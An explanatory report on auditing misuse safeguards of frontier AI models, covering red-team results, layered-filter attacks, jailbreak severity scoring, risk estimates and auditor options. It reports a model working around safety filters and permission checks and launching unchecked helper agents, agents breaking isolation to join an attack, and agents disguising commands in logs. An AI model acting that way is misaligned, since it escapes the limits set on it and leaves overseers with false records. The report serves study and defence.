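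Account checks are supposed to identify users and keep out people the company has banned. In June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and had to cut off access for everyone. An auditor might test whether a banned user can return under another name, or whether one person can spread suspicious requests over many accounts.

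Trusted-access programs give vetted people a version with looser safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos this way, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest version alongside expanded programs for life sciences and cybersecurity. Without such programs, a company has to choose between blocking vaccine researchers and helping people who pretend to be them. The model can't do the vetting, and Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. With the company's permission, an auditor could test the vetting by submitting a false application. The auditor would also check what happens when an approved scientist changes jobs or loses control of an account.

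Finally, the company has to protect the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without filters, monitors or account checks, and can train away its refusals, just as anyone can with an open-weight model. Auditors can hire security testers to try to break in and can check which employees have access. The security standard that Anthropic activated in 2025 was not designed to stop the most capable state-sponsored hackers, so passing an audit against it would be little evidence that the weights are safe from a hostile government.

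### How layers fail together

Suppose a model has three layers of safeguards, and each misses one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are independent, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three layers miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

Safeguard layers are likely to share blind spots when the same people build them from the same examples. In the village baking contest, suppose the company uses one American cookbook to train the model's refusals, its filter and its monitor. A beginner asks about croquembouche, the tower of cream puffs that French couples serve at weddings. The model answers, the filter lets the answer through, and the monitor classifies the conversation as being about pastry rather than wedding cakes.

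Attackers can also look for weaknesses in a combination of safeguards. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a test system of layered filters rather than using a company's product. On a set of seriously harmful requests, the filters stopped every attempt that used an established attack method, but a method the researchers designed specifically for layered defenses succeeded 71% of the time. An auditor who had tried only the established method would have reported that the filters stopped every attack.

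The model itself can weaken the other layers. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks while trying to finish a user's task. These cases, together with some in which the model launched helper agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. An auditor who treats the model and its filters as independent barriers would miss this possibility.

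An audit has to test each layer of safeguards separately to find out which ones block misuse, and test the whole system to find out what an attacker would face.

### Principles for evaluating safeguards

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*. It sets out five steps for a developer:

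1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which harms and which attackers they cover.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they are meant to work together.
3. Collect evidence on whether they meet the requirement.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are enough.

Setting the requirement before testing helps an auditor, because a developer that tests first can choose a requirement its safeguards already meet. The institute also distinguishes system safeguards, such as filters, from access controls and from maintenance, which keeps the other protections working. Maintenance is easy to neglect because it has no effect on a test before release. A company with excellent filters but nobody to read reports of new bypasses would do well in that test and could be exposed two months later.

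Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) has roughly the form the principles call for, since it argues that a particular set of safeguards meets a standard the company had already written. The public version leaves out proprietary details and information that could help attackers, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't check all the evidence.

The principles don't specify how strong the safeguards have to be, so a developer can follow all five steps and still set a requirement that is too weak.

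### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A red team can report how many hours it took to defeat the safeguards, but that number doesn't measure risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the two in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In their hypothetical example, a developer has an AI assistant that could help with a biological attack. The developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up before succeeding.

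A small example shows how this works. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose 200 people a year want to use the model in a biological attack. With ordinary tools, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With the model's full help, the chance is 1 in 10,000, so the model adds 0.00009 for each person who gets that help. If there were no safeguards, the model would add:

200 × 0.00009 = 0.018 attacks a year

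That is about one extra attack every 56 years. Now suppose the red team needs 40 hours to defeat the safeguards, and the developer estimates that only 5% of the 200 people have the skill and patience to do the same. Ten people would get through, and the extra risk would fall to 0.0009 attacks a year, or about one every 1,100 years.

This assumes that the ten don't share their method. If one of them posts it online, the other 190 can use it until the company fixes the problem. About seven more people get past the safeguards if the method works for two weeks of the year, and 95 more do if it works for six months.

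| Invented scenario | People who get through in a year | Extra attacks a year | One extra attack every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 200 | 0.018 | 56 years |
| Safeguards hold, no sharing | 10 | 0.0009 | 1,100 years |
| Shared bypass, fixed in two weeks | 17 | 0.0016 | 640 years |
| Shared bypass, fixed in six months | 105 | 0.0095 | 106 years |

In this example, taking six months to fix a bypass removes half of the safeguards' benefit. An auditor should therefore examine how quickly a company learns of bypasses and fixes them, as well as how long the red team took. Clymer and colleagues want developers to update the risk estimate during deployment, so that a newly discovered bypass raises it and prompts a response.

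The method gives an independent verification organization an estimate of the probability of a disaster with safeguards in place, which it would badly need under the FRONTIER Act. But the least certain inputs have the most influence on that estimate. Nobody knows how many people would try such an attack. The 5% is also a guess, and if the true figure is 20%, the risk in the second row is four times as high. The estimate of what the model adds has to come from trials with people, which have given wide ranges.

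An auditor can learn something from the calculation without trusting its final number. The argument is fairly strong if the developer's conclusion holds even when the auditor makes every input several times worse, and weak if the conclusion depends on exactly 5% of attackers persisting.

### What red teams have found

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed trials of filters. Its "constitutional classifiers" are trained on examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a protected model to answer ten dangerous questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in this trial meant a single method that worked on all ten.

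That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, and Anthropic opened it to the public for about a week in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing on a newer design had found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

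The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Finding them was becoming harder, though. For biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

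| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreak found | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype filters, 2024 | Over 3,000 hours | No | Too many for normal use |
| Revised filters, public challenge, 2025 | About 3,700 hours | Yes | 0.38 percentage points above normal |
| Newer filters, early 2026 | 1,700 hours | No | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |
| UK institute, earlier model | About 10 minutes | Yes | Not reported |
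| UK institute, later model | Over 7 hours | Yes | Not reported |

The rule of three gives a rough lower bound from the first result. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, and every hour has the same chance of success, finding one probably takes at least 1,000 hours on average. But 3,000 hours shared among 183 people is only about 16 hours each. One person who works on the problem for three months may learn things that nobody discovers in two days, and someone planning mass murder may be more motivated than a volunteer offered $15,000.

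The institute's seven hours and Anthropic's thousands of hours can't be compared directly either. The institute's testers were specialists, the systems were different, and the two organizations may have meant different things by "universal". A figure for hours is of little use unless the auditor also describes the testers.

The table includes the last column because a filter that blocks everything would prevent all misuse but be useless. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If one conversation in a million is malicious (an invented figure) and a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, it will raise about 500 false alarms for each malicious conversation, so staff can't investigate or ban everyone it flags.

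Companies are therefore under constant pressure to loosen their filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users with questions about their own lab results were among those who benefited. An auditor would want to rerun the robustness tests after a change this large, since the earlier results were for a stricter filter. Better training can sometimes improve both safety and usefulness, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

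### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

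The Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure. When the company tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The filters also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, the bypass got the model to answer requests within that margin but did not unlock the dangerous abilities the margin is meant to protect.

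The new filter stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more ordinary programming. If the answers in the remaining cases were useful, an attacker could probably get one by trying often enough. Anthropic says those answers lack the detail an attacker would need, but an auditor would have to read them to check. The figure also covers only one technique, so it does not measure how well the filter would stop others.

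Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said they found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30. In September, it reported no evidence of a highest-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. A government that learns of a bypass can't immediately tell how much it lets people do, and waiting could be dangerous if it lets them do a lot. But shutting down a model over something that older models will do for anyone does little to stop attackers. Fable 5.1 now lets every user search source code for flaws, though not finished programs whose source code is unavailable. Some of what counted as a bypass in June may therefore have been ordinary use by September.

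To avoid another argument of this kind, Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than their existing tools do, works on many kinds of tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 overall. The reviewer may raise the calculated score but may not lower it.

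Breadth is reasonable to measure, because most catastrophic attacks take many steps and a narrow bypass helps with only a few. The weak point is the comparison with existing tools, which include other AI models. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that affected software worldwide in 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before anyone knew of it would have been serious, while one that revealed it today would score zero. That makes sense for a single flaw that people have had years to repair, but less so for a general ability, because each dangerous model already on the market would lower the score of the next model's jailbreaks.

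### Whether one success defeats the claim

Some people would refuse to certify any model that a red team had broken. If one group can find a universal jailbreak, another can too, and the second group may not report it. A bypass can also spread easily. On this view, increasing the attacker's work from 10 minutes to seven hours doesn't change the outcome. Seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour costs $1,400, which the well-funded team in Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons could easily afford.

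Others reply that no model would meet this standard. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and the UK institute's record supports that. Other kinds of security don't require perfection. The American testing company UL gives some safes a rating of TL-30, which means that experts with ordinary tools could not open the door in 30 minutes of work. Such a safe can still be opened, but the delay gives a guard enough time to arrive.

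As with safes, an increase in the effort needed to break a model's safeguards is good evidence of protection if somebody is watching, because a long attack is then likely to end in a ban or a repair. It is better evidence of protection against amateurs than against governments, because amateurs are more likely to give up. The comparison with safes fails in one important way, since opening one safe doesn't open others of the same design, while a published jailbreak can work for everyone until the company fixes it.

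If one determined group gets past the safeguards, that disproves a claim that nobody can, but not necessarily a claim that novices can't, especially if the group had rare skills, needed hundreds of hours and kept its method private. A developer that wants credit for safeguards that have become harder to bypass should therefore have to say which attackers it means, how much effort it expects them to make, and how quickly it will close a bypass that becomes public.

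An auditor could certify, for example: "Five experienced testers spent 500 hours on this version and found no method that produced answers to most of our dangerous questions. In three drills, the company closed a newly reported bypass within two days." Those numbers are invented, but a second auditor could check real ones. If somebody later published such a method, the auditor would have to suspend the certificate until the company had fixed the problem and the testers had tried again.

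## Evidence after release and how long an audit stays valid

Far more people use a released model than any auditor could hire to test it, and a few of them want to cause harm. Records of what these users tried and how far they got can replace some of the guesses in a safety argument. But the model and the tools around it keep changing while those records build up, so the original audit goes out of date.

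### Misuse that companies have caught

Developers publish some of the cases of misuse they detect. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. That November, it described a spying campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating and banned the accounts as it found them, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, and that it mostly saw people using its models to speed up familiar methods.

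One documented case of misuse can refute a claim that no test could confirm. The spying campaign, for example, refuted any claim that Claude's safeguards at the time kept state-backed hackers from getting useful help. Cases also show who the attackers are and how long they persist. Without that evidence, a developer has to guess at both when it uses hours of red teaming to estimate risk.

Counts of cases are harder to use, because they depend on how hard a company looked. A company that reports twelve cases may have more misuse than one that reports none, or it may have better monitors. Planting test conversations helps correct for this by showing how much the monitors miss. If they find 60 of 100 planted conversations, they probably find about 60% of similar real ones, so twelve detected cases suggest about 20 in all. If they find no real cases, there could still have been three, since the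 monitors would miss all three about 6% of the time. The correction works only for misuse that resembles the planted conversations.

Some kinds of misuse are also much easier to detect than others. The spying campaign produced thousands of requests, sometimes several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Someone planning a biological attack might ask a few dozen questions over several months, and each could look like a student's question. Developers can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

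Records of real use can expose model behavior that doesn't appear in tests. As Krywko reports, the research lab Transluce found in August 2026 that leading models tended to answer a little more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced, because random samples of live use don't let anyone anticipate new problems.

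### What counts as an incident

Governments could collect a fuller record than companies choose to publish, but lawmakers have defined incidents narrowly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary of Commerce, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives were in imminent danger. The definition covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of the model, some kinds of deception of the developer by the model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk.

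A company would therefore have to report misuse only after a disaster, unless someone steals the weights. If it caught a user halfway through planning a biological attack and banned the account, the definition would not require a report. The spying campaign would probably not have counted either, because nobody has shown that it did $1 billion in damage. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn enough from, and auditors of misuse need such reports for the same reason.

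The 72-hour period also starts only when the company knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring would report late or never. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note that in the year after California passed SB 53, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent, and want California to make sure companies give the government enough information about the serious ones.

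### Why a quiet record proves little

No publicly known misuse of an AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act describe. ChatGPT has been available for about four years. By the rule of three, four years without such a catastrophe shows with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below three every four years. Developers stopped ruling out that their models could give serious help with weapons around May 2025. The period since then is shorter, so it shows only that the rate is below about two a year.

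In an invented example, safeguards cut extra attacks from one every 56 years to one every 1,100 years. The chance of four years without an extra attack would be 93% without the safeguards and 99.6% with them. Such a record is therefore only 1.07 times as likely if the safeguards work, so it should hardly change an auditor's mind about them.

The record may also show few or no attacks because someone who got help this year needs another year to act, or because investigators don't know that an attacker used a model. Most of the record also concerns weaker models. If those models lacked the knowledge to help with an attack, years without one are poor evidence about this year's model.

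### How people improve a model after the audit

Even if a company doesn't change a model after an audit, users can get more capability from it by improving their prompts or connecting it to other systems.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how large such gains were at the time. They asked how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and a new technique makes it perform as well as a model trained with a larger amount C′. The gain is:

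C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. For example, researchers taught a fairly small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts and mathematics. Asking a model to reason step by step needed no extra training and had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, though each answer took about ten times as much computation to produce.

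Many people who could never afford to build a frontier model could afford to use these techniques to improve one after an audit. The computing to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, which would be under $500,000 for a model of that size, and sometimes less than 0.01%, or $5,000.

The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, and a gain in arithmetic may not carry over to other tasks. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so an auditor in 2026 already sees some of the gains that surprised people in 2023.

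Later measurements vary with the test software, the model and the subject tested. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models' time horizons before and after METR moved its tests to new software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. On the same tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. GPT-4o also did significantly better with the old software, while the other three models showed no significant difference. OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss-120b helped far more in biology than in cybersecurity.

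Davidson and colleagues suggested leaving a safety buffer for such gains, as did Buhl and colleagues a year later. The results are so uneven that an auditor has little basis for deciding how large the buffer should be.

### A tenfold rise between yearly audits

A finding about a company can go out of date even if nobody improves the model the auditor tested, because the company releases new ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that gives:

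2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

By the next yearly audit, the best models would be able to complete tasks about ten times as long. METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time imply different amounts of growth:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023, as of January 2026 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
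| Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |

These figures come largely from software tasks and do not measure misuse. A model that can work ten times as long on a programming problem will probably be more useful to a hacker, but nobody has shown that it gives a novice in a laboratory ten times as much help.

Some people also doubt that the figures describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from standard tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a yearly audit would miss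 a smaller change than the tenfold rise suggests.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves, and it matters more for choosing an audit interval. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

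Even specialists have trouble predicting the pace a few months ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. In November, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. That makes the January guess look reasonable again, though the two sets are hard to compare. Legislators who write an audit interval into law are making a similar forecast, but for many years ahead.

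### When auditors should look again

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Visits at fixed intervals suit matters that change slowly, such as who in the company has the power to delay a release, but they can miss a short lapse. If a published bypass of a model's safeguards works for two weeks, a yearly visit has about a 4% chance of falling in those weeks, and a half-yearly visit about 8%. Good records would let the auditor discover the lapse later, though perhaps after an attacker had used it. A company could also release its riskiest model the week after a visit.

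Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit, lasting a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. One that takes months and relies mostly on direct evidence instead of the company's word might cost $1 million or more. That $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the Illinois Act covers.

Auditors could instead return whenever a model changes substantially, such as when the developer adds a feature or decides to publish the weights. Deciding which changes count is difficult. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, so a developer would have to know whether a change needed assessing before it could tell whether the rule applied. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Even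 with clearer criteria, a substantial modification would automatically require only a report from the developer, and the Under Secretary could choose whether to order a new outside assessment.

A rule about modifications also misses changes the developer doesn't make, such as better prompting methods that users share. Small changes also add up. Ten updates that each make a model 10% more helpful to an attacker together make it 2.6 times as helpful. Six limited reviews a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million. If every change to a filter required a review, the expense would give companies a reason to delay fixing a bypass, so it would be better to allow urgent fixes and review them afterwards.

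Automated monitoring makes the most sense for filters and settings, which can change at any moment. A program that regularly checked whether Anthropic's biological filters were running on contractors' chats could have caught the gap on the first day instead of after eleven months. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, including the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change counts as material.

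Automated monitoring finds only the problems it was set up to check for. For example, it could confirm that a filter runs on every chat but miss that users are sharing a way to defeat it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits with continuous access to cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought the lower of the two audit levels that rely on such access might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and others invested heavily.

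The FRONTIER Act addresses outdated favorable findings through supplemental reports, which an independent verification organization (IVO) must issue within seven days. This duty covers new information from any source, so it could apply to a bypass found by outsiders or an unexpected ability. But the seven days start when the IVO concludes that a finding is outdated, not when the model changes. If a developer added a feature in January and the IVO worked out its effect in May, a report one week later would be on time. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to judge the response. The Under Secretary might not see that judgment until 28 days after the IVO's original conclusion.

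Writing a supplemental report takes little work, but noticing that one is needed could take as much work as continuous monitoring. The bill largely lets the IVO decide how closely to watch. Only IVOs have to write these reports, so a developer too small to need an IVO would have a yearly compliance audit but no supplemental reports.

### Auditors who grow too close

Auditors may have to work inside a company to monitor it continuously. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who work and socialize with a company's staff will struggle to criticize people who have almost become their friends.

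Keeping auditors out of the building isn't a good answer, because Chiodo also says that they need access to people above all and can't do their work from documents alone, however many they are given. Automated monitoring helps a little because company staff can't befriend a program, but a person still has to decide which of its alerts matter.

A company could let resident auditors gather the evidence and have a second team, with no ties to the staff, decide whether the original finding still holds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could similarly order another assessment at any time to see whether an IVO's findings can be reproduced. That would add the cost of a second audit and require a second group of qualified auditors.

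## Who could carry out the audit

Few organizations could carry out even one of these audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment of frontier models is a young field and few groups can run rigorous and secure tests. An auditor testing for catastrophic misuse needs to understand weapons, get the best performance out of a model, keep the company's secrets safe, and be free to reach a conclusion the company dislikes. No organization today clearly meets all four requirements.

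### What the work demands

Expertise in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons is split among separate professions. A virologist who can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work may be unable to judge whether its code would break into a power station's computers. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, or some of the developers' work goes unexamined. To assess misuse, the team also needs people who understand what an attacker would have to do, and an AI company may not employ any.

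Some of the knowledge auditors need is secret. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen writes it. An auditor without a security clearance therefore can't get a reliable answer key for a test of what a model knows about nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessors may be particularly useful in classified or highly specialized areas, because developers may lack the data and expertise. But an auditor with a clearance may be unable to tell the public why a model passed or failed.

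The auditor also becomes a target for attackers. Testing what a model can do without safeguards requires a version that has none, so anyone who steals the auditor's login gets access to that version. The auditor's notes on which dangerous tasks the model does well would also help an attacker.

Expertise and independence are hard to find in the same person. In the village baking contest example, an accountant could confirm that the company's filter ran every morning but couldn't judge the model's advice on sugar flowers. A pastry chef could judge the advice, but the best ones in the village used to work for the company and hope to work there again.

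### The candidates

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has broken the safeguards of several companies' models and led the contest on detecting sandbagging. Because it is part of a government, it can also use staff with security clearances. However, it can test models before release only if the companies agree, and it describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, which is less than an audit.

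The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested Fable 5's safeguards in June. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate. He wants Congress to fund CAISI generously as a source of shared test methods and to leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

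Neither institute needs companies' fees, but both answer to governments that buy AI systems and want their own industries to succeed. A company may also share less with a government tester if it fears that a bad result will lead to a ban, which is a reasonable fear after the export controls on Fable 5.

Among the nonprofits, METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It is best known for its work on what AI systems can do on their own, not for work on weapons. SecureBio has the biological expertise but also writes many of the tests that developers use, so it would sometimes check companies' results on its own tests.

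Accounting firms know how to sample records, test internal controls and sign an opinion, tasks that make up much of a compliance audit. Security assessment firms can test whether a thief could copy a model's weights, but few firms of either kind employ virologists. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a security assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain if accreditation became compulsory.

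AI companies might also set up their own testing body. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea follows a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could afford to pay specialists well, but the companies might have a say in running it.

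The last candidate, the independent verification organization (IVO), doesn't exist yet because the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| | Knowledge of weapons | Classified information | Skill at testing models | Access to the company | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Biology and cyber specialists | Can use cleared staff | Experienced | By agreement | Government policy |
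| US CAISI | Can draw on other agencies | Can use cleared staff | Experienced | By agreement | Government policy |
| METR | Limited | Staff would need clearances | Experienced | By agreement | Needs companies' goodwill |
| SecureBio | Biology | Staff would need clearances | Experienced in biology | By agreement | Developers use its tests |
| Accounting and security firms | Mostly cyber | Some staff have clearances | Limited | By contract, or by law for a compliance audit | Fees and other business with the client |
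| Licensed IVO (proposed) | Depends on staff and subcontractors | Depends on clearances | Depends on staff | By law | The developer chooses it |

A team of organizations could cover more of the table than any one of them could alone. An accounting firm might examine the records while SecureBio ran the biology tests and a government laboratory handled nuclear questions. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract but would hold it fully responsible for the result. The lead auditor would therefore have to sign off on work it might be unable to judge.

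### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favorable conclusion after very different amounts of work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Contributors to the proposal included people from METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, any of which might carry out such audits.

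| Level | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a model, filters on or off, and some internal documents | Testers found no evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with all safeguards removable, samples of training and test logs, unredacted safety cases and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
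| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company has kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

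An AAL-1 auditor can turn off the filters, but an inability finding for misuse requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which auditors don't get until AAL-2. To retrain the model without the developer's help, an auditor would need its weights, which come with full access at AAL-3.

Higher levels mainly protect against a company that lies or makes mistakes. An AAL-4 team could establish that a company has no hidden models and still misjudge whether the model it is testing would help a novice make a weapon.

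Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. They thought AAL-4 might follow in late 2027 but were much less certain.

The rules on auditor independence also get stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors would only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would need accreditation, several sources of revenue, and waiting periods before staff could move between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

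### Six days at OpenAI

One METR review from 2026 examined AI agents that broke out of their assigned task, and another examined how fast AI was speeding up a company's research. Both show what outsiders can achieve with good access, though neither was an audit of misuse.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company invited METR to examine their behavior. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

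The visit was originally planned to last two days. In its first report, METR questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, and in its second, it pointed out that the data was incomplete. After each report, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more data. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve the data as well as comment on it.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't read all of this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. An auditor of cyber misuse who relies on a model's logs could also be working from partly false records.

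OpenAI set the scope, and METR could not examine the company's own investigation, its planned fixes, or a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. The Decoder reported that METR later called for fuller investigations of such incidents. Investigators would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

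### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second review was longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic between mid-August and late October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

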